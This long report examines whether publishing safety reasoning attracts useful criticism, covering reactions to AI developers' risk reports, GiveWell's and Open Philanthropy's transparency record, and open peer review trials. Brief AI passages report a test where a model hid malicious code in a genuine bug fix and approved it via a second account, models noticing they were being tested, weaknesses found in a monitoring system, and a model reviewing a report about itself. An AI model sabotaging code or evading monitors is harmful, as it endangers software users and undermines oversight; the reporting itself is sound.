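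The responses to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro allow a closer comparison because they concern the same model. Google launched it in March 2025 and published a six-page model card about three weeks later. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights campaign group, called the documentation "meager". In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking an international promise to be open about its safety testing. These critics could only say that information was late or missing. By then DeepMind had also published its argument that the model could not scheme, and Barrett and colleagues later found 20 defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) in it.

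This is some of the best evidence that publishing detailed reasoning leads to more specific criticism, since the difference can't be due to the model. It isn't conclusive, because the later reviewers were a different group and spent four person-months on a task the parliamentarians had not attempted. The earlier complaints also served a purpose, since nobody can review a document until the developer publishes it, and developers sometimes decline to. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

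### Scorecards

Several organisations grade developers against one another. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the uncontrolled development of powerful AI, has a panel of experts assign the grades in its AI Safety Index. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI got a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta each got a D. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

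These grades make it easy to see which companies publish less than others, and give them a reason to fill the gaps. They are weak criticism, because Anthropic can't learn from a C+ which of its claims is wrong, though some of the indicators behind the grade are more useful. Scorecards based on documents can also reward openness more than safety. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, gave its highest score in 2025, 95 out of 100, to IBM, which doesn't build the most capable models. The average company scored about 40, down from 58 the year before.

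### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a three-sentence declaration. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists signatories who rarely agree about AI, from the safety campaigner Max Tegmark to Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

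The statement doesn't cite any system card or risk report. Anthropic had published an answer to the statement's main charge in August. It conceded that its work speeds up AI development elsewhere, because rivals copy its models' outputs, its research spreads, and its success attracts investment. But it argued that having a careful company in the lead brings benefits, such as better safeguards and more disclosure, and concluded that the benefits of its continuing to develop AI outweigh the harms. Mowshowitz doubted that Anthropic could be objective about this but could see both sides. The signatories don't say which harms they think Anthropic underestimated or which benefits they think it imagined.

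They have a reasonable defence. Their complaint is about Anthropic's strategy, and a risk report that rates today's models as "low" risk doesn't settle whether anyone should race to build much more powerful ones. They also take their premise from the company's own warnings. Short declarations are a normal way to show how many people share a view. In 2023 the same centre published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI that cited no evidence, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it.

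The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), which announced the statement, is more specific. According to Constantin, the centre charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. The charge about pausing is correct and easy to check by comparing the old and new versions of the policy. The word "quietly" in the statement is less fair, because Anthropic published the new policy and outsiders analysed it.

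The evidence on lobbying is mixed. Anthropic supported California's transparency law and wrote in August that it opposed federal measures to override state laws. But in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic that would have overridden much state law. He thought it was stronger than a rival bill in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than no bill.

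The best reply to the signatories on motives is Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), published a month before their statement. Alexander argued that the heads of AI companies had given the same warnings before they had companies to promote. He also cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but it doesn't refute the statement, because a company can believe its warnings and still profit from the reputation they bring.

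Some of the people behind the statement have interests of their own. Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, was the adviser who defended xAI over Grok 4, and one of xAI's co-founders signed the statement. Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, which published its own condemnation, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), on the same day. The institute's panel had ranked Anthropic first in 2025, but this doesn't contradict the condemnation, because the ranking was relative to other developers and Anthropic's grade was only a C+.

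The statement is mostly a performative response to Anthropic's published safety reasoning, though the charge about the pause commitments is substantive. The table shows how one response from each group does on the four tests.

| Group | Response | Specific | Can be checked | New to the developer | Bears on a conclusion or decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commentator | Mowshowitz: the total risk cannot be "very low" if one part is "low" | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Yes, though the final rating stays the same |
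| Journalist | The Next Web: Anthropic narrowed a threshold that its models might have crossed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Academics | Summerfield and colleagues: research on scheming needs better controls | Partly | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Lawmaker | Casar: were the three hacking incidents the only ones? | Yes | Only by Anthropic | Unclear | Yes |
| Scorecard maker | Future of Life Institute: C+ | No | Partly | No | Weakly |
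| Rival | Marks: Grok 4 has no published safety tests | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, on whether to publish |
| Campaigners | *The MisAnthropic Statement*: Anthropic is not a safe company | No | No | No | Perhaps, for investors |

### Too few readers and too little time

At three minutes a page, the August report takes more than nine hours to read, before any checking. Mowshowitz, who reads such documents for a living, found it hard to read and apologised in advance for errors of interpretation. Readers also have to keep up with system cards. Between the February and August reports, Anthropic followed Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A review as thorough as Barrett and colleagues' would take four person-months for each model, and other developers were releasing models too.

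Outsiders who test the models themselves also have little time. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with an early version of Opus 4.6. According to the system card, Apollo Research first received a version of the model less than two weeks before the release and soon found that the model often said it was being tested. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial new experiments, which would have taken too long. Anthropic disclosed this, but a hurried reader could mistake the mention of an outside tester for the tester's approval.

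A short test can reveal a lot if testers already know what to look for. The institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models between 25 and 28 July 2026, with the usual safeguards off and internet access available. According to ai.rud.is, models acted against real targets in ten runs. In the worst case, a model hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project and used a second account to approve it. Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts when it published the August report.

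Few organisations can do such work, and the same ones serve several companies. METR has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, so time spent on one company's report may leave less for the other's. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also order an external review of a risk report but had not done so for the August one, as both Mowshowitz and The Next Web pointed out.

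### Can AI do the reading?

An AI model can read 186 pages in minutes, so it could in principle make up for the shortage of experts, but the evidence on whether it can judge what it reads is discouraging. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Sarah Wang repeated the test on newer models in November. Two scored near chance, and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

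With only 92 pairs, 95 out of 100 attempts at random guessing would score between about 40 and 60 per cent. The best result in August was therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the later scores are not proof that models have got worse. The gap between the models and the humans is more informative. But choosing the more promising of two research proposals is a different task from finding a mistake in a finished argument, and models may be better at finding mistakes.

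Anthropic reported that a METR employee had attacked its monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those the company already knew about. Mowshowitz at first found this reassuring. He changed his mind while editing, after feedback from Claude Opus, because the report meant that Anthropic had been running the system with worse weaknesses it knew about.

The largest trial so far is the Claude review that Anthropic printed in the August report. Anthropic asked the Mythos 5 model whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew, and The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. The model called the misalignment section candid on the whole. Besides the passage that Anthropic conceded was overly reassuring, it found that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that Anthropic had removed one of the most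 informative incidents about its models' alignment from the public version.

The model's criticisms are better than most of what human readers produced in the first few days, but the comparison is uneven because the model could see the company's records. It was also reviewing a report about itself, a conflict of interest that it disclosed at the start. A misaligned model would have a strong reason to call such a report fair, so the model's criticisms deserve more trust than its praise. Readers could not have found out on their own that an incident was missing from the report. Anthropic published the model's complaint about the omission without describing the incident, so readers still cannot judge how serious it was.

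## What GiveWell and Open Philanthropy learned from publishing their reasoning

AI developers have published long arguments about the safety of their models for only a few years. Two American charitable organisations have published their reasoning on other subjects for much longer, and have written about whether it helped. GiveWell recommends charities and posts the spreadsheets it uses to estimate how much good each one does per dollar. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began as a GiveWell project and gives away money, most of it from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

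Holden Karnofsky co-founded both organisations. In 2007 he thought foundations were foolish not to ask the public for advice, but by 2017 he had concluded that the public had taught him very little. According to the Wikipedia article *Holden Karnofsky*, he joined Anthropic in 2025, and he co-wrote the company's pilot risk report that year. His verdict is valuable because few people have published so much of their reasoning for so long. But it is one man's recollection, and both organisations have left enough records to test it.

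### Karnofsky's change of mind

GiveWell (December 2007) asked the big foundations to show that they were experts and not "an old boys' club". Two weeks later, Karnofsky wrote in GiveWell's *Transparency, measurement, humility* that foundations that kept their data and reasoning confidential showed "the most unbelievably mind-blowing arrogance of all time". He argued that deciding where to give was so hard that even Bill Gates would benefit from more outside opinions.

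Readers objected within hours. One pointed out that Gates already had advisory boards, staff and conferences for outside opinions. Another predicted that an open invitation would attract so many scams and bad ideas that finding the good advice would not be worth the effort. Karnofsky conceded in the same thread that he had overstated the value of feedback, and said that secrecy also mattered because it kept ordinary donors from learning what foundations knew. So the public comments changed his view a little, and one commenter anticipated the conclusion he would reach nine years later.

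By 2014, Open Philanthropy's staff had come to understand why foundations kept quiet about their reasoning. Open Philanthropy explained that a careless page could damage its reputation, so for most pages a staff member who had not written the text checked every statement. Writing about its own decisions also meant writing about the charities it funded, and agreeing on the wording with them could take months. It still thought transparency was worth the effort and risk. The staff doubted that any reader had checked most of their claims, but a reader could pick one surprising claim and follow the links and footnotes to the evidence. Before publication, the charities also corrected important mistakes in drafts about their work, which they knew from the inside.

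In September 2016 Open Philanthropy stopped writing about each grant in depth by default. Until then, it had explained any exceptions on a page of its website. Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, gave several reasons for the change. The organisation had hired specialists and relied more on long conversations with experts, so its real reasons for a grant had become harder to explain. He had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about the risks of advanced AI, and they still gave only an outline. Open Philanthropy had also moved into contested areas of policy, where opponents could use a published plan to defeat it. Its grant officers no longer wrote one document for both their colleagues and the public, so each public account took extra work.

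Karnofsky also noted that few readers could respond usefully to an argument they had seen only in part. An organisation that publishes less of its reasoning can therefore get worse criticism, which then looks like a reason to publish even less. GiveWell avoided this cycle because it looks for charities whose case it can make with public, checkable information, and Karnofsky thought near-complete disclosure was still the right aim for GiveWell.

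He gave his fullest assessment in an early 2017 essay. After nearly a decade of publishing, he was "hard-pressed to think of cases", especially in recent years, in which a public comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new point and changed the organisation's views. He had received plenty of valuable criticism, but from a small number of people who followed the work closely, knew the subject well and usually had some private relationship with the staff. Comments from everyone else tended to be reasonable but familiar, apparently unreasonable, or hard to understand. He had also come to worry more about people who quote in bad faith, and about careless public remarks that might offend the few experts whose advice he most needed.

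Karnofsky still wanted to publish a lot. Writing for the public forced him to clarify his thinking, and he learned from the reactions which parts were most controversial. Public documents also attracted people who liked the organisation's approach, and some of them later became the well-informed critics he valued. He wondered how the next generation of such critics would develop if all serious conversations took place in private.

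The essay also explains which criticisms he answered, and this may account for some of his disappointment. He looked for specific claims that, if true, would mean Open Philanthropy was doing the wrong thing, and he often ignored vague dissatisfaction. He read the summary of a long critique to decide whether to continue, and felt no duty to read anything over five pages just because it was about his organisation. These rules are sensible for a busy person, but they would have made him miss a stranger's good objection if it first appeared late in a long critique.

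### What his readers said

Several readers replied that Karnofsky had counted only the benefits to himself. One said that Open Philanthropy's published research had saved months of duplicated work. If readers gain a lot, publishing may be worthwhile even when the author learns nothing, though the author then has less reason to do it.

Others thought Karnofsky's categories guaranteed the result. A stranger who read the website, emailed a good objection and ended up discussing it regularly with the staff would then count as an insider, so the number of strangers who had helped would remain at zero. Karnofsky agreed that this sometimes happened. He saw it as a reason to publish enough to interest the right people, but not to explain every decision or answer every critic.

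Insiders may also stop listening. One reader observed that people often become less willing to change course as they gain influence, and that they tell various stories about why. Karnofsky had already partly admitted this, writing that his failure to learn from outsiders might reflect his organisation's own flaws, and that he had probably valued public discussion more when he was an outsider who needed information. He worried that his views might harden, but did not think debating in public would do much to stop it.

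Another reader blamed vague writing. He listed four posts he considered vague, which averaged 4 comments, and four he considered specific, which averaged about 16. This is weak evidence, because he chose the posts himself and, as a third reader pointed out, flawed posts often get more comments than sound ones. But it is hard to raise an important new objection to a post that makes few definite claims.

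### A calculation that outsiders could not see

In 2006 *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a report backed by the World Bank and the World Health Organization, estimated that treating children for common intestinal worms cost $3.41 per disability-adjusted life year (DALY) averted. A DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The estimate made deworming look like the second-best buy in global health, and an article in *The Lancet*, several charities and GiveWell itself repeated it.

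GiveWell's staff thought the figure was suspiciously low. They corresponded with six scholars over several months before they got the spreadsheet behind it, which contained five errors (GiveWell, *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*). Correcting them raised the cost to $326.43 per DALY, 96 times the original figure.

Almost all of the supposed benefit came from preventing a single symptom of roundworm infection, mental impairment. The calculation was far off, as the figures for children aged 5 to 14 in Latin America show.

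| | Original spreadsheet | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Children with the impairment | 21.6% | 0.23% |
| Severity, where 0 is full health and 1 is death | 0.463 | 0.024 |
| DALYs lost each year per 1,000 children | 100 | 0.05 |

The share of children was wrong for two reasons. The analysts had treated every child at risk of the impairment as having it, although only about 5 per cent did, which made the number 20 times too high. They had also applied a count for a million children to a group of 208,530, which multiplied the error by almost five. The severity figure was wrong because an official table had swapped the values for two symptoms. Together, these mistakes made the estimate for this symptom wrong by a factor of about 1,850. The final estimate was less inaccurate because it included other symptoms with smaller errors.

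A simple check against official figures would have exposed the problem. If 22 per cent of Latin America's 110 million children of that age had been so badly impaired, they would have lost 11.2 million DALYs a year, but the official worldwide total for roundworm was 915,000. GiveWell concluded that no expert on worms could have reviewed the calculation, even though the chapter had 18 authors. Outside experts could not review it either, because they could see only the final figure of $3.41.

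Readers could find another error in the same report unaided, because it gave the cost of treating a different worm disease as $3.36 to $6.92 per DALY on one page and, correctly, as $336 to $692 on another.

GiveWell also made mistakes in its first email to the spreadsheet's creator, missing one of the five errors and miscalculating the long-term effects. It published the corrected spreadsheets and asked readers to look for more errors. It still considered deworming promising, at perhaps $30 to $80 per DALY, because the corrected figure left out lasting benefits and probably understated the harm done by some worms. But it stopped relying on the report's other estimates unless it could check the calculations. Giving What We Can's *Neglected tropical diseases* reconsidered the charity's own case for deworming in light of the five errors.

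The episode is good evidence that errors survive when outsiders can't see the workings. It is weaker evidence that publication alone would have exposed them, since GiveWell had a strong reason to check, months to spend on it and scholars willing to help. A smaller case from January 2013 provides some evidence that publication can expose errors. GiveWell (2013) published an account by a reader who wanted to understand its deworming estimates, worked through the public spreadsheets without having to ask anyone for access, and found a couple of errors.

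That case falls within the decade Karnofsky was describing, but it doesn't contradict him, because he was looking for important new considerations and a spreadsheet error isn't one. His test leaves out this kind of criticism, which is especially easy when the workings are published.

### The Happier Lives Institute's objection

GiveWell's model of deworming relies mainly on an experiment in Kenya that followed schoolchildren into adulthood. In surveys about 10, 15 and 20 years later, those who had received more treatment tended to earn and spend more. GiveWell averaged the results and assumed the benefit would stay the same over a 40-year working life.

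In July 2022 McGuire, Dupret and Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, which researches cost-effective ways to increase happiness, pointed out that the benefit of deworming had fallen from one survey to the next. They estimated that it shrank by about 12 per cent a year, which would cut the total benefit by 60 per cent and put nearly all of GiveWell's recommended deworming charities below its funding threshold.

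When the critics contacted GiveWell before publishing, its staff already knew about the decline but had never published their reasons for leaving it out. The critics could see GiveWell's assumptions in its public spreadsheet, but had to talk to staff to learn the reasons for them.

Alex Cohen, a senior researcher at GiveWell, publicly agreed that GiveWell had given the decline too little weight, but he pointed out an error in the criticism. If a benefit falls from $300 to $200 to $100 over three years, the average is $200. McGuire and colleagues had in effect started at the average and let the benefit fall from there, which made the total too low. Starting from the result of the first survey would double the initial value. Cohen guessed that a proper correction would lower the estimate by 10 to 30 per cent, and that if GiveWell had made it in 2019, it would have given deworming $2 million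 to $8 million less of the $55 million it had given since then. McGuire and colleagues later added a note to their post accepting the smaller figure.

GiveWell and its critics also disagreed about the 87 per cent discount GiveWell had applied to the Kenyan results, which it thought were too good to be true. GiveWell said that if it lowered the measured benefit, it would also reduce the discount. The critics replied that nobody should adjust one part of a calculation to keep a mistake in another part from changing the answer.

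This does sound like cheating, but GiveWell had a reasonable defence. It had started with a sceptical guess and was combining it with the evidence, giving more weight to whichever was more precise. In its illustration, the initial guess is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and a study then finds an effect of 10 with a standard deviation of 1. The guess gets 16 times the weight of the study, so the combined estimate is:

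(16 × 0.5 + 1 × 10) / 17 ≈ 1.06

If the study had found 5, the combined estimate would be:

(16 × 0.5 + 1 × 5) / 17 ≈ 0.76

The evidence is half as strong but the estimate falls by only 28 per cent, so the discount should shrink. The critics were still right that readers could not have worked this out from how GiveWell presented its model.

GiveWell made its correction in 2023. In *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, Cohen gave equal weight to two interpretations of the surveys. If they were three imprecise measurements of a constant benefit, its lifetime value was 0.115 on GiveWell's scale. If the benefit was declining, the value was 0.093. The average is 0.104, about 10 per cent below the old figure. Cohen called the equal weighting "highly subjective". He had also looked at ten studies of other childhood programmes and conditions. Three suggested that effects shrink with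 time, two suggested that they grow, and five gave mixed results.

The proposed correction of 60 per cent therefore ended up as 10 per cent. The criticism was still useful, because GiveWell changed its model, credited the critics and explained a judgement it had not previously published. The case is only partly evidence against Karnofsky's view. The critics were professional researchers who talked to the staff in private, much like the well-informed people he had described, but they needed GiveWell's public spreadsheet to find the problem.

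In October 2022, Green (2022) reported in *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* that GiveWell had removed those programmes from its list of top charities. The timing suggests that criticism prompted the removal, but this is uncertain because GiveWell had not yet worked out its correction, and a 10 per cent reduction may not be enough to remove a charity from the list.

Published calculations also let outsiders revisit the subject. SoGive, another charity analyst, replicated GiveWell's deworming analysis and calculated its own version of the discount. The Happier Lives Institute's *A dozen doubts about GiveWell’s numbers* estimated that changes to GiveWell's model of a mosquito-net charity would together lower the charity's estimated effects by 29 per cent.

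### Paying for criticism

The deworming critique helped persuade GiveWell to announce the Change Our Mind Contest in September 2022, which offered prizes for critiques of its cost-effectiveness estimates. GiveWell received 49 entries and awarded two first prizes of $20,000 each, eight prizes of $5,000 each and $500 to each of the other 39 entrants. It also paid $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute, which brought the total to almost $120,000. A GiveWell researcher read every entry and listed 100 separate suggestions to track.

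Noah Haber won a first prize for an essay about uncertainty. If ten programmes are equally good but a funder knows much less about some of them, its estimates for those will be further from the truth in both directions. The highest estimate will therefore probably be for a poorly understood programme, and will probably be too high. A funder that always backs the highest estimate will give too much to programmes it understands badly. GiveWell had heard versions of this argument before and had never fully dealt with it, but thought Haber showed unusually clearly how the problem could affect its rankings.

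Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present won the other first prize for a review of GiveWell's work on clean water. GiveWell concluded that they had probably found an error in one calculation. They also pointed out an inconsistency that GiveWell had not noticed, which was that it discounted future deaths in one analysis but not in another. GiveWell rejected their proposal to include a study whose results it considered implausible. Overall, it expected their entry to change its estimate for one programme, Dispensers for Safe Water, by 5 to 10 per cent. GiveWell later declined to renew a grant to that programme because of the programme's own results, not because of their entry.

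GiveWell expected the contest to move some money between programmes but not to change which charities it recommended. It also learned why some critics had gone wrong. Several had proposed things it was already doing, because the relevant calculation was in a separate spreadsheet or had a confusing name. Others had noticed a problem with its mosquito net model without identifying the exact fault. GiveWell had fixed that fault months earlier in an internal version it had not yet published, so these entrants had spent their time on a model its staff had already replaced.

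A post on a statistics blog, *GiveWell’s Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023), called the contest a fantastic idea, because even a tiny improvement is worth paying for when an organisation distributes tens of millions of dollars. The arithmetic is right, since half a per cent of $50 million is $250,000, more than twice what GiveWell paid in prizes. But changing an estimate by 10 per cent does not improve giving by 10 per cent, because the world gains only if the money goes somewhere better as a result. GiveWell's staff also had to spend time on the 100 suggestions.

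A second contest that year had a much wider subject: criticism of effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy both have close ties to the movement. The contest drew 341 submissions, and the judges divided $120,000 among 31 of them. One judge who read 170 entries found dozens of new points, but most entrants repeated the same points, some of which dated from 2011. He also found that many academics had criticised a version of the movement that was years out of date. His account resembles Karnofsky's complaint about comments that are reasonable but familiar.

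The largest award, $25,000 for a pair of essays, went to Alex Bates, who described himself as a relative outsider. He had rebuilt the whole model from GiveWell's public spreadsheets and thought GiveWell's failure to analyse uncertainty was an extremely severe error. A GiveWell staff member who signed only as Andrew replied that each of the specific errors Bates listed was either not an error or too minor to change a grant. For example, Bates believed GiveWell had counted indirect deaths from malaria for one charity and forgotten them for another. GiveWell answered that it had estimated the second charity's effect differently, from a pooled analysis of research on nets.

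GiveWell did accept Bates's broader advice that its models needed a better structure and were too hard to follow. Of the people in these records, Bates comes closest to the kind of unexpected critic that Karnofsky could not remember meeting. His criticism was more useful on the model's design than on its individual numbers.

The people who run a criticism contest also decide what counts as good criticism. In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the organisers for paying for criticism at all, but asked which kinds their announcement implied they would not reward. The judges gave him a small prize, although many disagreed with him. They also rewarded some fairly abstract philosophy, but gave nothing to an essay that warned of conflicts of interest in the movement's dependence on Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and one of its biggest donors. When the results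 appeared, a commenter asked why nobody had looked into where his money came from. Weeks later his company, FTX, collapsed, and in 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud. Neither the essayist nor the commenter had discovered the fraud, so a prize would not necessarily have prevented anything.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy held its AI Worldviews Contest to find essays that might change its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. It awarded $225,000 to six essays, including two first prizes of $50,000 each. One first-prize essay argued that long-term interest rates would be much higher if investors expected transformative AI soon. The judges stressed that they did not endorse every argument and had sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published any resulting change in its forecasts or grants, so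 outsiders can't tell whether its views changed.

GiveWell's most productive critics were its own staff. In 2023 they red-teamed its four top charities, deliberately looking for flaws, and found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (2025) estimates that in the following year this led to about $37 million in grants that it would not otherwise have made and prevented about $20 million in others, out of roughly $340 million. The Happier Lives Institute's criticism would have moved $2 million to $8 million over several years.

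The comparison makes the staff look better than it should, because they estimated their own effect and had the authority to change the grants. An outsider could also have made their most valuable finding from public information. GiveWell had relied on a single source for the number of people who die of each disease, and other published sources sometimes disagreed with it sharply.

One of the four mistakes was too little contact with outside experts. Staff spent 240 days at conferences and on site visits in 2024, up from 60 the year before, and GiveWell thinks this helped it avoid about $4 million in grants. This supports Karnofsky's view that the best criticism comes from people who know the subject. It also shows that an organisation may have to seek them out, even after publishing its spreadsheets for years.

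### Muehlhauser's advice on reasoning transparency

Much of the wasted effort in these cases came from critics who could see GiveWell's numbers but not its reasons. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had addressed this problem in his 2017 guide, *Reasoning Transparency*. He wanted readers to be able to tell how much an analysis should change their minds, which depends on both its conclusions and how the author reached them.

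Muehlhauser mainly advised authors to begin with a summary that links each conclusion to the section supporting it, to say which considerations matter most, and to state how confident they are in each major claim and why. Their confidence might rest on a careful review of the research, a quick look at one study, an expert's remark or a hunch. He did not object to hunches if they were labelled as such. He also recommended quoting sources with page numbers and sharing data and code.

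Under this advice, GiveWell might have written about deworming: "We assume that the benefit stays constant for 40 years. We are only moderately confident in this. The surveys suggest a decline, but they are imprecise, and we have not checked whether the benefits of similar programmes fade. If the benefit does decline, our estimate could be much too high." A critic who read this would have known that GiveWell was aware of the possible decline, and could have started with the missing check on similar programmes, which Cohen carried out only after the criticism. McGuire and colleagues asked for much the same thing when they urged GiveWell to explain its models in writing, show how much each assumption affects the result, and separate evidence from judgement.

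GiveWell has since moved in this direction by producing 15-to-25-line versions of its top-charity models. But a short model omits details that a critic may need, and a full explanation takes a long time to write. Karnofsky spent 70 hours on two posts. An author who admits to a hunch also gives hostile readers something to quote. And authors can label only the assumptions they know they are making. The analysts who used the wrong severity figure for roundworm did not know it was doubtful, so they could not have flagged it, and a critic would have needed the spreadsheet to find the mistake.

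## What experiments on open peer review show about criticism

The records of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy have no comparison group, but several medical journals have run experiments on peer review, the process in which experts criticise a paper before an editor decides whether to publish it. Since the 1990s, editors at these journals have randomly assigned papers or reviewers to more and less open forms of review.

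### Naming, publishing and open comment

"Open peer review" can mean that a journal tells authors who reviewed their paper, publishes the reviewers' reports, or lets anyone comment. *The present and future of peer review* distinguishes naming reviewers from publishing their reports because journals often do one without the other. According to *Prevalence of Short Peer Reviews in 3 Leading General Medical Journals*, *The BMJ* publishes reports with the reviewers' names, while *BMC Medicine* publishes reports but lets reviewers stay anonymous.

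Naming reviewers and publishing their reports both expose the critic to public scrutiny. A developer that publishes a risk report exposes its own reasoning, and its critics can choose whether to sign their objections. Open comment is therefore the closest match to publishing a safety document. Naming reviewers and publishing their reports are closer to what METR does when it posts a review of Anthropic's risk report under its own name.

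Every reviewer in the randomised trials described here received the whole paper, so none of the trials varied how much of the authors' reasoning reviewers could read. The trials show how critics behave when they expect other people to see their criticism, but not whether a more detailed document attracts better criticism.

### Trials of naming and publishing

The *BMJ* ran the best-known trials. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) describes the earlier one. The researchers picked two reviewers for each of 125 papers, then randomly chose one to be asked to let the authors learn their name and kept the other anonymous. *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010) tested publication. All the reviewers signed their reports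 for the authors, but for half the papers, the reviewers were told after agreeing to take part that the journal might also post their reports online. The *British Journal of Psychiatry* published its own trial of naming reviewers in 2000.

All three experiments used versions of the same quality scale. Raters who do not know which group a review belongs to score it from 1 to 5 on seven questions: whether the reviewer discussed the paper's importance, originality, method, presentation and interpretation of results, whether the comments were constructive, and whether the reviewer backed them up with examples. The *BMJ* team decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.4 points would not matter to an editor.

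| | *BMJ*, 1999 | *British Journal of Psychiatry*, 2000 | *BMJ*, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Authors learned the reviewer's name | Authors learned the reviewer's name | The journal might post the signed report online |
| Sample | 113 papers, 226 reports | 408 reports assigned, 358 returned | 471 papers, one report each |
| Quality, open against control | 3.09 against 3.06 | 3.35 against 3.14 | A difference of 0.04 |
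| Time taken | About the same | 123 minutes against 99 | 182 minutes against 157 |
| Recommendations | No significant difference | 18% advised rejection, against 33% | No significant difference |
| Refusals | 35% against 23% | 24% declined or did not reply, before assignment | 55%, before assignment |

None of the differences in quality reaches 0.4. Only the psychiatry trial found a statistically significant improvement, of about half that size. The 2010 result is fairly precise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.17, so publication almost certainly had no large effect on the quality of the participants' reviews.

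The 1999 trial offers one hint of an improvement. Authors rated the named reviewers significantly higher for backing up their comments, which is close to what makes criticism substantive. But this was the only significant result in 14 comparisons, seven using editors' ratings and seven using authors', so it could easily be luck.

Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review of biomedical journals*, pooled the trials of naming reviewers and found that it improved reports by 0.14 standard deviations. Given the spread of scores in the 1999 trial, that is about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. If we picked one signed and one unsigned report at random, the signed one would be better about 54 per cent of the time. They left the 2010 trial out of the pooled estimate because its control group had also signed, so the estimate doesn't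 measure the effect of publishing reports. *Survey on open peer review* did cover publication, and about three in five respondents expected it to improve reviews.

### Who agrees to be exposed

The 2010 trial may understate the effect of publication in two ways. First, the *BMJ* posted reports only for the papers it accepted, 50 of the 225 in the publication group, so a reviewer who advised rejection had little reason to expect their report to be posted. Second, reviewers learned about the study before they agreed to take part, so those who disliked the idea had probably dropped out. Those who remained may have been careful people who would have written much the same report anyway. The reviewers who refused did not know which group their paper was in, so the 55 per cent refusal rate does not measure the effect of publication.

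The psychiatry trial shows how misleading this kind of selection can be. Reviewers who had refused to take part still reviewed papers for the journal anonymously, and their reports scored only 2.78 on average. An editor who compared signed reports with reports from people who would not sign would have found a gap of almost 0.6 points. Signing itself accounted for about 0.2 of that, and the rest came from differences between the reviewers who would sign and those who wouldn't. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports* (Kowalczuk, Dudbridge and colleagues, 2015) found that reports were about 5 per cent better at a journal with open review than at a similar one without it. That difference is hard to interpret for the same reason, since nobody had assigned the reviewers at random.

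The clearest drawback of naming reviewers is that more of them decline to review. In the 1999 trial, 44 of the 125 reviewers who were asked to be named declined, compared with 29 of the 125 who would stay anonymous. The true difference could be anywhere from almost zero to 24 percentage points. Only nine of the 44 gave opposition to open review as their main reason, though some of the others may have left it unsaid out of politeness.

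Publishing reports without names seems to put off fewer people. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior in five scholarly journals* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) examines a pilot at the publisher Elsevier, using 18,525 reviews from 2010 to 2017. Reviewers had to let their reports be published but could withhold their names. The share of invited reviewers who agreed to review fell from 43.6 per cent before the pilot to 30.9 per cent during it, but it was already falling, and it also fell at five similar Elsevier journals outside the pilot. After allowing for the trend, Bravo and colleagues found no significant effect on willingness to review, recommendations or the time reviewers took.

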